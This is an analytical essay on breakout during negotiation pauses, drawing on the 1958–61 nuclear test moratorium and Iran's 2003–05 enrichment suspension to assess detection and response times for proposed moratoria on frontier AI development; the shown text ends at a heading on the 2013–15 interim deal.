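# Breakout during negotiation pauses and what it implies for moratoria on AI development

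## What breakout during a negotiation pause means

In the autumn of 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a treaty to ban the tests permanently. The halt lasted nearly three years, as McDonnell recounts in *Working with the Adversary* (2023), and ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union began a new series of tests that it had prepared during the talks.

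A negotiation pause is a halt to some activity, agreed or declared in parallel, while the parties negotiate a lasting settlement. Breakout is a push from the position that the pause permits to a decisive capability before the other side can respond. Most of the literature on breakout concerns nuclear weapons, particularly in the case of Iran. The question now also applies to artificial intelligence, because several published plans would have the United States, China and the leading AI companies stop work on more capable models for a period. Under one of them, Plan A of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the two governments would pause development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long each country would have to act if the other advanced in secret, and whether that time would last as long as the pause.

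### Forms of pause

Arrangements for halting weapons work differ in what binds the parties and who checks on them. The loosest is the moratorium, a declared suspension of an activity, often without a treaty or inspection. Simon Cleobury, an arms control specialist at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, writes in RSIS's *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?* (2024) that a moratorium binds a state politically but not legally. The state can revoke it at any time, and because each state declares its own, there is seldom any provision for inspection. France, Russia, Britain and the United States all have moratoria on producing fissile material for weapons (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction), and it is hard for outsiders to know whether production has stopped. Cleobury also suggests that a state might secretly build up its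 capability to test during a test moratorium, intending to revoke the moratorium later. Other states might not notice this preparation, although an actual test would be obvious.

An interim agreement puts the halt into a negotiated text, usually with an end date, that applies while the parties work on a fuller agreement. Its legal weight varies. The Interim Agreement of 1972, which capped American and Soviet missile launchers, was a formal accord between governments. The same package created a Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body for questions of compliance (Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*). The Joint Plan of Action of November 2013, under which Iran limited its uranium programme during talks with six powers, was only a political commitment, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, carried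 out inspections and reported regularly on its implementation.

A treaty binds its parties in law, normally after ratification, and they intend it to last. Many treaties have standing bodies that deal with compliance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, by which most states renounced nuclear weapons, relies on the IAEA, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had a Special Verification Commission. A negotiation pause can consist of parallel moratoria or an interim agreement, and the parties usually hope it will lead to a treaty. Inspection probably affects the risk of breakout more than legal force does, because signing an agreement does not help the other parties learn of an advance any sooner.

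### The technologies at issue

Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that bombs and most reactors depend on. Enrichment raises that share, typically to 4 or 5 per cent for modern power reactors and about 90 per cent for weapons, according to *How Close Is Iran to the Bomb?* (Samore, 2022). Iran enriches with gas centrifuges, tubes that spin uranium in gaseous form at very high speed to separate the heavier isotope from the lighter. One centrifuge enriches very little uranium, so operators link them in large groups. Essentially the same technology makes reactor fuel and bomb material, and with a stock of partly enriched uranium, some of the work towards either is already done.

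Making plutonium for a bomb requires a reactor, which produces plutonium in its uranium fuel, and a separate plant to extract the plutonium from the spent fuel. Iran never had an extraction plant. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* gives this as one reason for treating uranium as Iran's more accessible route to a bomb.

A nuclear test is a trial explosion that designers use to learn whether a weapon works and how they might improve it. It comes after many steps of design and site work, most of which are still allowed under a ban on explosions.

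Developers train an AI model by running a program that processes very large amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model to improve its outputs. These numbers are the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model or train it further without repeating the original training. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability yet reached.

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The calculations run on AI chips, which perform huge numbers of them in parallel and which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Gan uses "compute" more broadly, to mean a company's chips, data centres and electricity, and divides its use among serving customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. All three uses draw on the same chips, so a company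 that halts training keeps the means to resume it and can still earn money from the chips by serving customers.

### Breakout and the advances that resemble it

Breakout time is how long a party would need to reach a defined endpoint from its current position. For Iran, governments set that endpoint at enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The endpoint is based on what the IAEA's safeguards glossary calls a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making an explosive device cannot be excluded. A country with that much material is still well short of a usable weapon. Samore cites an Israeli military intelligence officer's estimate that Iran could take as long as two years to turn the material into a weapon, though a test device could take less than one. But producing the material is the hardest technical step for most countries, and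 inspectors can watch it happen at declared plants.

Even with the line fixed, estimates of breakout time are uncertain. Samore compares making them to predicting an athlete's time in a race the athlete has never run. For Iran just before the nuclear agreement of 2015, Samore puts breakout time at one to two months, while Michigan Public (2015) reported a consensus of two to three months. Olli Heinonen, formerly the IAEA's deputy director-general for safeguards, estimated in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* that breakout would take three months with the centrifuges then running, and four to six weeks if Iran also switched on its idle ones.

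AI development has no agreed finishing line, so Gan treats breakout as complete when a secret programme overtakes the halted leader, and concedes that this is an assumption. In the paper's calibration, a leader that waits out a full 36-month pause still reaches the last milestone first. The definition therefore makes sense only if a temporary lead is worth having, for example because its holder could use it before the other side catches up.

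Several other kinds of advance look like breakout, and the differences matter because they call for different answers.

Sneak-out is the same push made in secret, usually at sites the state has not declared. *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?* (Acton 2014) argues that it is the more likely danger. By then the IAEA had found six countries in violation of their commitments (Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Romania and Syria). All six had hidden their work, and none had tried to take declared material while under inspection. American intelligence agencies took the same view of Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*. However, the record can include only states that were caught, and the inspection of declared sites may itself drive cheats elsewhere. A state can also switch from sneak-out to breakout. Another Washington Institute paper counts North Korea among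 the states caught sneaking out and adds that it later broke out openly. Some pushes would combine the two, with part of the work at a declared site and the rest at a hidden one, and these are better called sneak-out because the decisive part is secret.

A permitted advance is progress in an activity that the pause does not forbid. Suppose a pause stops a state from running its centrifuges, and the state uses the time to finish a plant that prepares uranium for them, as Iran did at Isfahan during its talks with European governments. If the terms allow work on the plant, the state has breached nothing, and it is not breaking out because it has made no push for a bomb. It has still moved closer to one, since it will have material to feed the centrifuges when it restarts them. If it then enriched that material straight through to weapons-grade uranium, that run would be the breakout, and the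 plant would have made it shorter. Any pause that allows related work leaves room for such advances, and AI pauses would allow some. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a long moratorium that would still allow narrow systems for biology and medicine, with the list of allowed activities growing as understanding improves.

Hedging is a policy of keeping the option of a weapon within reach without deciding to build one. It differs from permitted advance, which is a change in what a state can do. Levite's *Never Say Never Again* uses hedging, alongside outright reversal and restraint, to explain why the dozens of nuclear states that forecasters in the 1960s expected never appeared. A state that runs one inspected enrichment plant at a steady rate for ten years and ships the product abroad has the option of a weapon, but its breakout time hardly changes, so it is hedging without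 advancing. If it adds a second plant that the rules allow, it is doing both.

Open escalation for leverage is different again, because the party wants the other side to see it. In 1975, American intelligence observed that a handful of allies had tried to extract concessions from Washington by threatening to acquire nuclear weapons (Volpe 2018, *Threatening Proliferation*). Volpe (2023) finds in *Leveraging Latency* that some states won concessions from superpowers this way, but many others failed.

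One hard case is a state that announces it will exceed an agreed limit next month, lets inspectors watch it do so, and offers to go back in return for sanctions relief. That is a breach but not yet a breakout, because the state is using the advance as leverage, which it would lose by racing to a weapon. Samore interprets Iran's conduct after 2018 this way and uses the term "creep out" for gradual expansion at declared sites under inspection. Writers apply that term both to growth within agreed limits and to small open breaches, so it doesn't by itself establish whether a state has complied.

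Knowing a state's motive helps in choosing a response, because a state that wants a bargaining chip may settle, while one bent on a weapon probably will not. But intentions can change faster than plants, and a new plant shortens breakout time by the same amount whatever its owner intends.

### The timing condition

A pause protects its parties against breakout only if

*time to detect + time to decide + time for the response to work < breakout time.*

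In the Washington Institute paper, Heinonen expressed the same idea for Iran as the sum of "detection time and action time". For AI, Gan adds the delay in detecting a secret advance to the delay in restarting a halted programme, and says the total must be shorter than the rival's catch-up time.

Time to detect depends mostly on concealment. If Iran made no attempt to hide a violation, Heinonen expected the IAEA to notice within about two weeks at worst, and its governing board to need another week or two before taking formal action. If Iran did hide it, the laboratory analysis of environmental samples would take at least two months, and a second round of samples and questions another month or more. (The IAEA glossary uses "detection time" in another sense, for the time available to detect a step towards a weapon. That is a deadline for inspectors, where Heinonen was estimating how long they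 would take.)

Deciding how to respond to a suspected violation also takes time. Derasat's *The Iran Time Bomb*, a reprint of a Washington Post article by Michael Hayden, Heinonen and Ray Takeyh, estimates how long each step might take. American agencies and laboratories might need months to confirm that a violation had occurred. The IAEA would then need months more to seek access and argue over the evidence, and the Security Council at least a few further months to agree on penalties. Only after that would sanctions start to hurt. The article concluded that the one-year breakout time the Obama administration was seeking might be too short. It argued against a deal then under negotiation, and in its timeline each institution waits for the one before it. It acknowledged that Washington could use force without waiting, but noted that Washington had never done so over an arms control violation.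 That precedent carries less weight since the American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

The last interval runs until the response takes effect, which can be long after it is announced. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), Iklé argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator who expects the gains to outweigh the consequences. His 1961 follow-up, as summarised by Roberts, added that a response that only restores the earlier military balance may leave the violator no worse off for having tried. A party can therefore meet the timing condition and still fail to deter a violation, but if it cannot meet the condition, its response will come too late however severe the penalty.

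As a hypothetical example, suppose that detection takes 4 months, the decision takes 3, and the response takes another 6 to have its effect, for a total of 13 months. If breakout takes 12 months, the pause fails, because only 8 months remain after detection and the decision and response need 9. Those 8 months are the response window, the time in which the other side can still answer a discovered advance effectively. If breakout takes 18 months, the window is 14 months, and the same institutions finish with 5 months to spare.

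The usual remedies address different parts of the sum. Verification, which means collecting and assessing evidence on whether the parties comply, shortens detection. Tripwires and snapback both shorten the decision. A tripwire is an observable event that the parties agree in advance will trigger a stated response, and snapback is the automatic return of suspended penalties unless the parties act to stop it. A sunset clause ends a restriction on a fixed date unless the parties renew it, which limits how long they stay bound if the sum changes.

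The condition can stop holding without anyone cheating. If a party with a breakout time of 18 months builds a plant that the pause does not cover, its breakout time might fall to 12 months. The other side still needs 13, so the condition fails, and an inspector has no violation to report. The condition can also fail if the other side lets its own teams and facilities run down. If its response then takes 12 months instead of 6, its total rises to 19, and even the original 18 months are too few.

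According to Samore, breakout time for uranium depends mainly on the combined power of a state's centrifuges and the enrichment level of the material it already holds. If an agreement caps only one of these, the other can still grow. Heinonen warned in 2015 that research on newer centrifuges, by some estimates ten to twenty times as efficient as Iran's oldest model, could greatly reduce whatever breakout time an agreement secured. The 2015 agreement itself let Iran gradually bring in better centrifuges from the tenth year. By the fifteenth year, according to Samore, breakout time would have fallen from about a year to a couple of months even with Iran in full compliance.

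In Gan's model of an AI pause, neither country trains a stronger system and the capability gap between them stays fixed, but installed computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a secret programme would run faster the later it began. A follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch the halted leader if it began at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began a year in, and 5.7 months if it began two years in. These figures come from assumed growth rates in an illustrative scenario, and the times would be longer if chips accumulated more slowly. Gan gives the example of an inspection system that takes ten months to find a secret advance. If the programme began on the first day of the pause, inspectors would find it soon enough, provided the leader could restart within two months. If it began a year later, the follower would already have overtaken the leader by the time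 the inspectors reported.

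## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

The 1958 moratorium stopped nuclear explosions but not the design and site work that precedes them, and inspectors had no right to check for such work. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and carried out more than 40 tests in about two months. The United States took almost eight months to respond with atmospheric tests, in large part because it was less prepared.

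### The rush before the halt

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet government announced that it would stop testing and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished an unusually intense series of tests, while the Americans were about to begin a series of their own. McDonnell writes that President Eisenhower was furious because Moscow had reserved the right to test again if the Americans went ahead as planned.

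Eisenhower's advisers disagreed about whom a halt would favour. The Defense Department believed American weapons were ahead, but it argued that a halt without inspection would hurt the United States by forcing its laboratories to drop programmes. James Killian, the president's science adviser, thought a pause would favour the side already ahead. A government working group, whose 1958 report the State Department later published, could not agree whether a halt would be a net military gain or loss.

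Eisenhower went ahead with the Pacific series and enlarged it, expecting that he might announce a pause afterwards. On 22 August he offered to suspend testing from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban were due to open in Geneva. Both sides then rushed to test before the deadline. The Americans carried out a second series, and the Soviet Union conducted 17 tests in September and October. Eisenhower remarked that there had been "more testing than thinking". Both countries therefore began the pause with new results that their laboratories could study for months without another explosion.

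Testing did not stop cleanly when the moratorium began. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) reports that on 30 October the Soviet Foreign Ministry claimed the right to keep testing until it had matched the number of American and British tests since March. The Soviet Union exploded two more devices on 1 and 3 November, after the talks had opened. Eisenhower replied that this released the United States from its own commitment, but that he would continue the suspension "for the time being".

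### Talks about inspection, and a halt without it

The Geneva talks immediately stalled over what to settle first. The Soviet delegation wanted the three governments to agree on a permanent halt to testing before settling the means of control. The Western delegations wanted the control system first because they feared ending up with a ban that nobody monitored.

Their plan provided for 160 to 170 control posts around the world, each with a staff of 61, along with ships, aircraft to sample the air, and teams to visit the site of any event that instruments could not identify as natural. None of this existed during the moratorium because the parties were still negotiating it, so each side relied on its own instruments and intelligence services.

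In January 1959 Killian told Eisenhower that results from the last American test series showed the system could detect underground explosions only down to about 20 kilotons (the force of 20,000 tons of TNT), not 5 kilotons as experts had previously thought. The Americans concluded that they needed many more stations or a treaty that exempted smaller explosions, and the number of on-site inspections became the central dispute. By February, McDonnell writes, the State Department no longer expected a treaty it could accept, and a senior official told a White House meeting that the aim was now to avoid the blame for failure. The talks continued for almost three more years.

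Even the full Western plan would have done little to detect preparations for testing. The posts, flights and visits that Jacobson and Stein describe were all meant to detect and identify explosions, so a country could have spent a year preparing a test site without triggering any of these measures.

The formal promises, meanwhile, grew weaker. In August 1959 the United States extended its suspension to the end of the year, and the Soviet Union replied that it would not test unless the Americans or British did. On 29 December the Americans announced that their commitment was ending but promised public notice before any test, according to the nuclear history site Sonicbomb. The United States still did not test, but the halt now depended on its voluntary restraint and the conditional Soviet promise.

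France, which had made no promise to stop testing, exploded its first device in the Sahara in February 1960 and its fourth on 25 April 1961. Jacobson and Stein think the French programme may have seriously worried Moscow, because it showed that a halt among three powers would not stop a fourth from testing and that Washington and London could not or would not restrain their ally. They leave open whether Soviet complaints about the programme were sincere, but Soviet negotiators became much less flexible in the spring of 1961.

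### Suspicion and pressure in Washington

American officials worried mainly that the Soviet Union was testing secretly underground. In April 1961 the intelligence agencies judged this unlikely because exposure would do Moscow too much political damage. President Kennedy then asked a panel of scientists under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky to look again. The panel wrote, "We do not know," in the State Department's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing*. It had noted some suspicious activity, but other technical work could explain it equally well, and the Soviet Union could have tested underground without American intelligence finding any trace.

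The panel thought that three or four years of extensive secret testing could give the Soviet Union the lead in warhead technology if the United States continued not to test. But it found that none of the American tests then under discussion was too urgent to delay for a reasonable time. Brown replied for the Pentagon in *Letter From the Director of Defense Research and Engineering (Brown)*. He agreed that the evidence was insufficient and concluded that it was prudent to assume the Soviet Union might have been testing.

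No published evidence has shown that the Soviet Union tested secretly during the moratorium. Jacobson and Stein found none in 1966. They mention a claim by the writer Earl Voss that the Defense Department had come to think secret tests probable, but they considered the seismic signals inconclusive. The Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *General Summary of the Soviet Underground Nuclear Test (UNT) program* sets out the official Soviet list of tests, which dates the first underground explosion at the Semipalatinsk site to 1961. The list leaves out experiments with a force below one ton of TNT, so it doesn't rule out secret tests that small.

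The Americans were also carrying out very small experiments. In October 1959 Eisenhower approved a series for January 1960, each with a nuclear yield of less than one pound of TNT. McDonnell finds it unclear whether they were meant to make weapons safer and more reliable or to study the limits of monitoring. In August 1961 Kennedy raised the ceiling for laboratory tests to one ton, about two thousand times higher. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, had asked for the increase and suspected that Soviet laboratories were already working to a higher limit. The two governments had never agreed on the smallest experiment that counted as a test.

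Pressure for full-scale testing came from several directions. Time's *The Atom* reported that the weapons laboratories had reworked their old data and developed theories they could not check, and that some specialists had drifted into other fields. The 1958 working group had written that a halt's effect on the laboratories would depend on how long it lasted and whether the staff believed it was permanent. Two days after the November 1960 election, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission publicly called for an early return to underground testing. In February 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff urged Kennedy to resume testing if another sixty days of talks produced nothing. By July, a Gallup poll showed that the public favoured resuming tests by more than two to one, whatever the Soviet Union did.

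Some of Kennedy's staff doubted the military argument. In a May 1961 memorandum, since published by the State Department, Robert Komer of the National Security Council staff wrote that neither side could expect to gain a real lead over the other if both tested. But he accepted that a "voluntary, unpoliced moratorium" would become dangerous as secret Soviet testing became more likely.

Kennedy was also moving towards resuming tests. On 8 August, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Minutes of the 490th Meeting of the National Security Council*, he said it was clear that the United States should resume testing fairly soon, although the coming session of the UN General Assembly made the timing awkward. John McCloy, his disarmament adviser, recommended waiting until 1962. Kennedy had not decided by the end of August. Even if the Soviet Union had not resumed testing, the United States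 might well have ended the moratorium within a year.

### Who prepared, and who did not

Kennedy considered ordering preparations for a large test series but decided against it. He reasoned that the United States could not keep the preparations secret and that other countries would see them as a decision to test, so he would suffer the political damage of testing without getting any results. The government did prepare some tunnels in Nevada for research on detecting nuclear explosions and on their peaceful uses. In mid-August Kennedy concluded that the Atomic Energy Commission might announce contingency preparations for underground tests later in the autumn.

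The Soviet government could prepare to test without announcing it. Experts whom Jacobson and Stein cite estimated that the autumn series took at least six months to prepare, and more likely a year or longer. The work may have started soon after the Paris summit collapsed in May 1960, and must have been under way by 21 March 1961, when the Western governments brought new concessions to Geneva. Yet in Vienna in early June, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told Kennedy that the Soviet Union would not resume testing until the United States did. His foreign minister gave the American secretary of state the same assurance.

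Khrushchev may not have been lying about his intentions. A government can prepare for tests while still undecided about holding them, so preparations are difficult evidence to act on. If American intelligence had seen the work at the test sites in May, it would have learned that the Soviet Union could test soon, but not whether it intended to.

The Americans did have other kinds of warning. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the spring talks, McCloy wrote in April that the Soviet negotiators evidently meant to avoid a prompt agreement. Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, cabled during the summer that he believed the Soviet Union was preparing to test. Khrushchev told McCloy that Soviet scientists and generals wanted to test a 100-megaton bomb. In response, the United States increased its surveillance as far as it could but did little else.

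Dean and McCloy also offered to let Soviet or neutral experts examine the American test sites if the Soviet Union opened its own. Such inspections might have exposed the preparations. Soviet officials rejected the offer several times as "impractical".

### The Soviet series

The Soviet news agency TASS announced the resumption of Soviet nuclear testing on 30 August 1961, at seven in the evening Washington time. American intelligence had learned of the announcement beforehand, and the White House condemned it about two hours later. The Soviet statement cited the French tests and the tension over Berlin. The first explosion followed on 1 September.

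In the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), Kennedy gave the official American count of the Soviet tests as more than 40 in two months, 14 of them of a megaton (a million tons of TNT) or more. The largest, on 30 October, yielded 58 megatons and was a reduced version of the 100-megaton design. More than half the tests served to develop new weapons, especially powerful warheads light enough for existing missiles. A summary of the Soviet programme published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) puts the combined yield of the 1961 and 1962 tests at 220 megatons, 77 per cent of the total from all Soviet nuclear explosions.

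On 7 September, six days into the series, the American intelligence agencies explained the resumption in the CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961). They concluded that the Soviets had been preparing at the test sites for many months as a contingency, and had probably decided in late July to go ahead. They saw two motives. The first was that Soviet weapons designers had a growing list of things to test, of which missile defence was probably the most urgent, and Khrushchev had said that his military leaders were pressing for tests. The second was Berlin. Khrushchev had been trying since 1958 to force the Western powers to accept a change in West Berlin's status, and that summer they had responded with military preparations. In the agencies' view, he turned to testing as a more forceful show of strength because others had not moved the Western powers.

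The agencies also believed that in the spring Soviet leaders had expected the Americans to resume testing first and take the blame. By July or August this no longer looked likely, and Moscow had to decide for itself whether to resume. The agencies inferred all of this before they knew what the tests were for, but it fits the timetable that Jacobson and Stein reconstructed, in which preparation started long before any decision.

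### How long the American answer took

Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, first proposed on 3 September that all three governments stop testing in the atmosphere, with no international inspection. Khrushchev refused, but by then Kennedy had ordered underground tests, on 5 September. The first took place on 15 September, two weeks after the first Soviet explosion. The tunnels in Nevada probably helped the United States test this soon. The series was minor, however, and McDonnell cites historians who consider it of little technical value because the laboratories had prepared it at short notice with poor instruments.

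Atmospheric tests took far longer. In October officials were still discussing whether to reactivate the old Pacific site at Eniwetok, according to a list of documents from the State Department. Kennedy announced on 2 November that he was ordering preparations, and the first atmospheric test came on 25 April 1962, 236 days after the Soviet series began. About two months of that delay came before the announcement and nearly six months after it. Part of the delay was by choice, because Kennedy wanted a full review first and his science adviser, Wiesner, saw no critical need for atmospheric tests (*Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*).

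These dates show roughly what the United States would have gained by preparing earlier. If the Americans had begun the same six months of work on 21 March 1961, when the Soviet preparations must already have been under way, they would have been ready by about mid-September. But to start then, they would have had to detect those preparations almost immediately and act without knowing whether Khrushchev would go ahead.

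The delay did not prove disastrous. Kennedy said that the autumn tests had not by themselves given the Soviet Union nuclear superiority, so the series was not a successful breakout in the strict sense. But Soviet laboratories now had enough data for two or three years of work, and he thought another series without comparable Western progress might give Moscow a dangerous advantage. The Soviet Union had by then conducted 30 tests of a megaton or more, compared with 20 by the United States before the moratorium.

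### Whether the Soviet Union broke a promise

Legally, there was no agreement to break in September 1961. The three governments had never signed one. In October 1958 the Soviet Union had claimed a right to continue testing, a week later Eisenhower had declared himself released from any obligation, and the formal American pledge had lapsed at the end of 1959.

It is weaker as a defence of Soviet conduct, because Khrushchev broke a political promise. The promise of August 1959 depended on American and British restraint, and neither country had resumed weapons tests in the ordinary sense. The condition did not cover French tests. On a strict reading it might have covered the small American experiments, but the Soviet government did not give them as a reason. Khrushchev had also repeated the promise in person less than three months before the first explosion.

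Neither answer matters much for the problem of breakout, because the preparations were a permitted advance that broke no promise. A binding treaty with the same terms would also have allowed them. Such a treaty would have made the first explosion a more serious act, and might have deterred it, but it would not have made the Americans any more ready to respond.

### Kennedy's verdict

Kennedy announced the atmospheric tests in a broadcast address on 2 March 1962. He offered to cancel them if the Soviet Union signed an effective treaty, with inspection, before they were due to begin in late April.

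Kennedy also considered whether the United States could accept another informal halt while staying ready to test. He said his government had studied this thoroughly and found it impossible, because a free society could not keep its best scientists working on an experiment that might never take place, or hold large laboratories on standby until another country broke an agreement. The laboratories' experience since 1958 partly supports him. However, the government had not seriously tried to maintain standby readiness before the Soviet tests, and in 1963 it committed itself to doing so when it accepted a partial test ban.

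Kennedy said Americans had learned enough about broken negotiations, secret preparations and the value of a long test series "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". After 353 negotiating sessions, he believed the Soviet Union would not accept an effective ban as long as an informal one could keep the West from testing "while they prepare in secret".

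## Iran: enrichment during suspensions, interim deals and stalled talks

Unlike the test moratorium, Iran's 2003 suspension of uranium enrichment came with inspectors, who reported every few months. The suspension did not clearly cover a factory that Iran needed for enrichment, so Iran used the time to finish building it. A second halt, which began in 2014, covered more and held until a full agreement replaced it. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and the two sides then negotiated on and off for years with no freeze in place, while Iran's breakout time fell from about a year to less than a week.

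### What Iran suspended in 2003–05

In February 2003 Iran acknowledged that it was building two enrichment plants at Natanz, a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges and a commercial one for more than 50,000. The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2005) reprints the IAEA reports on what followed. In June the agency's board encouraged Iran not to put uranium into the pilot plant, but Iran put uranium into it within a week. In September the board called on Iran to suspend all enrichment-related work and gave it until the end of October to account for its past activities. Hassan Rouhani, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, took charge of the problem, and Iran invited the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany to Tehran.

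On 21 October Iran told the ministers that it would suspend "all uranium enrichment and reprocessing activities as defined by the IAEA". (Reprocessing is the extraction of plutonium from used reactor fuel.) The ministers left the definition to the IAEA, and the scope of the suspension changed with each later document.

| Date | Document | What Iran suspended | Conversion plant at Isfahan |
|---|---|---|---|
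| 21 October 2003 | Tehran statement | Enrichment and reprocessing, as the IAEA defined them | Not mentioned |
| 10 November 2003 | Iran's notice to the IAEA | All activity at Natanz, production of feed material for enrichment, and enrichment-related imports | Production covered, construction not mentioned |
| 29 December 2003 | Iran's note on scope | Running, testing and installing centrifuges at Natanz, and putting nuclear material into any centrifuge | No pledge, only a statement that Iran was producing no feed material |
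| 24 February 2004 | Iran's notice after talks in Brussels | Also assembling centrifuges and, as far as possible, making their parts | Not mentioned |
| 15 November 2004 | Paris agreement | All enrichment-related and reprocessing activities | All tests and production covered |

The Isfahan plant turns uranium ore concentrate into uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. The European governments had hoped that the IAEA's definition of enrichment would stop work there. In *Did Hassan Rouhani Dupe Europe in 2003?*, Peter Jenkins, the British ambassador to the agency at the time, explains that its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, instead chose a narrow definition that covered centrifuges and the plants that house them. The Europeans tried to renegotiate as soon as they could, but took almost thirteen months from the Tehran meeting to bring Isfahan fully under the suspension.

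Inspectors could see most of what Iran was doing in the meantime. On 12 November 2003 Iran shut down the centrifuges in the pilot plant. The IAEA sealed the equipment that fed them, kept the hall under surveillance and checked its seals and instruments every month. It confirmed that no centrifuge at the plant had run since and that Iran had installed no new ones. It was also monitoring Isfahan, where it had been checking construction against Iran's design information since 2000. Between November and mid-January Iran assembled about 120 centrifuges, adding to the roughly 800 it had already made. The inspectors counted the new centrifuges too, but Iran had not ruled out assembly in its December note on the scope of the suspension.

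The suspension also brought inspectors wider access. Iran agreed to act as though it had ratified the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and lets them visit more places, and it admitted them to workshops on military sites. But in January 2004, when the IAEA asked, Iran acknowledged that it had drawings of a more advanced centrifuge. It had left these drawings out of a declaration that was supposed to cover all its nuclear activities.

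### Rouhani's account

Rouhani described the talks in a speech to the Supreme Cultural Revolution Council, an Iranian policy body. The Tehran journal *Rahbord* printed the speech on 30 September 2005. In English extracts published by the United States Institute of Peace as *Rouhani in his own words*, he says that Iran agreed to suspend work only in areas where it had no technical problems. Iran was installing equipment at Isfahan while the negotiators talked in Tehran, and "creating a calm environment" allowed it to finish the work there. Longer extracts, in Rouhani's *Beyond the Challenges Facing Iran and IAEA Concerning the Nuclear Dossier* (2005), show that Iran's leaders had decided to suspend parts of the programme before the ministers arrived, and would have done so even without a deal.

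In *Nuclear Decision-Making in Iran*, Kane (2006) took the speech as confirmation of the more cynical Western view that Iran negotiated mainly to gain time. That may be right, but the speech is weaker evidence than it looks, because Rouhani was defending the suspension to senior officials at home and had every reason to play down what Iran had given up. The wording is also uncertain, since *Iran*, a report by the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, presented the remark about technical problems as something the Europeans had come to believe.

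USIP places Rouhani's speech in mid-2005, but Kane dates it to Ramadan 2004. The printed text supports Kane's date, because Rouhani ends by telling his listeners to get ready to break their fast. If Kane is right, Rouhani was speaking before the Paris agreement took effect, and his boast concerns a period in which Iran was largely free to work at Isfahan.

Rouhani's figures are hard to match with the inspectors' counts. He said that Iran had gone from about 150 centrifuges at the start of the talks to about 500. The IAEA had counted roughly 920 by early 2004, so he may have meant only the machines that were ready to run. It is also hard to believe that Iran had no technical problems left in enrichment, since it had first put uranium into a centrifuge at Natanz in June 2003 and by August had tested a group of just ten. The inspectors' reports support what Rouhani said about construction at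 Isfahan, but they give much less support to the idea that Iran gave up nothing that mattered.

### Two replies

Jenkins denies that Rouhani tricked anyone. In his view, ElBaradei's definition allowed Iran to complete the plant, test it and start production without breaking the Tehran agreement. He regrets that nobody tied the length of the suspension to the IAEA's investigation, because Iran could then have ended the suspension by satisfying the inspectors.

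Iran officially blames Europe. In Meier's *Interview with Ambassador Ali Asghar Soltanieh*, conducted in January 2006, Iran's envoy to the IAEA said that Iran had extended the suspension to Isfahan because the Europeans promised to get its case off the agency's agenda, which they failed to do. In August 2005 they offered a settlement that ruled out any enrichment in Iran, which Soltanieh considered a violation of the Paris agreement. That agreement required the suspension to last only as long as negotiations continued, so he argued that Iran was free to resume the suspended work.

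Jenkins accepts part of this. He traces the breakdown to March 2005, when the Europeans rejected an Iranian proposal for limited enrichment under close monitoring. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, concluded that the Europeans wanted the suspension to last indefinitely, and in August he ordered the plant to restart. The Europeans thought Iran had gone back on its bargain, but did not think it had acted dishonestly, because Rouhani had never promised a permanent halt.

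### Breach or permitted advance

The construction Rouhani described was a permitted advance. No document before November 2004 prohibited Iran from installing equipment at Isfahan, and inspectors knew that it was doing so.

Whether producing hexafluoride there broke the suspension is harder to judge, a difficulty Jenkins does not discuss. In its notice of 10 November 2003, Iran promised not to make feed material for enrichment, but by the end of December it said only that no such production was taking place. When Iran announced in the spring of 2004 that it would test the plant with uranium, the IAEA replied that this would amount to producing feed material. Iran answered that its suspension did not cover this. The November wording favors the agency's reading, so the first production runs probably broke a pledge, though it was voluntary and Iran had since reworded it.

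On 8 August 2005 Iran began feeding uranium into the plant again. This broke the Paris terms unless the talks had already ended, as Soltanieh maintained. ElBaradei's remarks the next day suggest they had not. According to the IAEA's *Transcript of the Director General's Press Statements on Iran* (2005), he called the restart unilateral and noted that the two sides were still due to meet later that month and again in September. But Iran had warned the Europeans in advance and acted in full view of inspectors, so there was nothing to detect. The restart was also not a breakout, because uranium hexafluoride is still a long way from weapons-grade uranium.

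The suspension delayed Iran's work at Natanz. Before the Tehran meeting, Iran had planned to fill the pilot plant with centrifuges by the end of 2003 and to start moving centrifuges into the large plant in early 2005. Instead, it resumed enrichment only in February 2006 and announced in April that it had reached 3.5 per cent. The suspension delayed work at Isfahan far less. Kane cites an IAEA report that the plant there made 110 tons of uranium hexafluoride between September 2005 and April 2006, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it to weapons grade. Without the Isfahan plant, Iran would have restarted its centrifuges with little more than the one tonne of hexafluoride it had imported in 1991.

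### The interim deal of 2013–15

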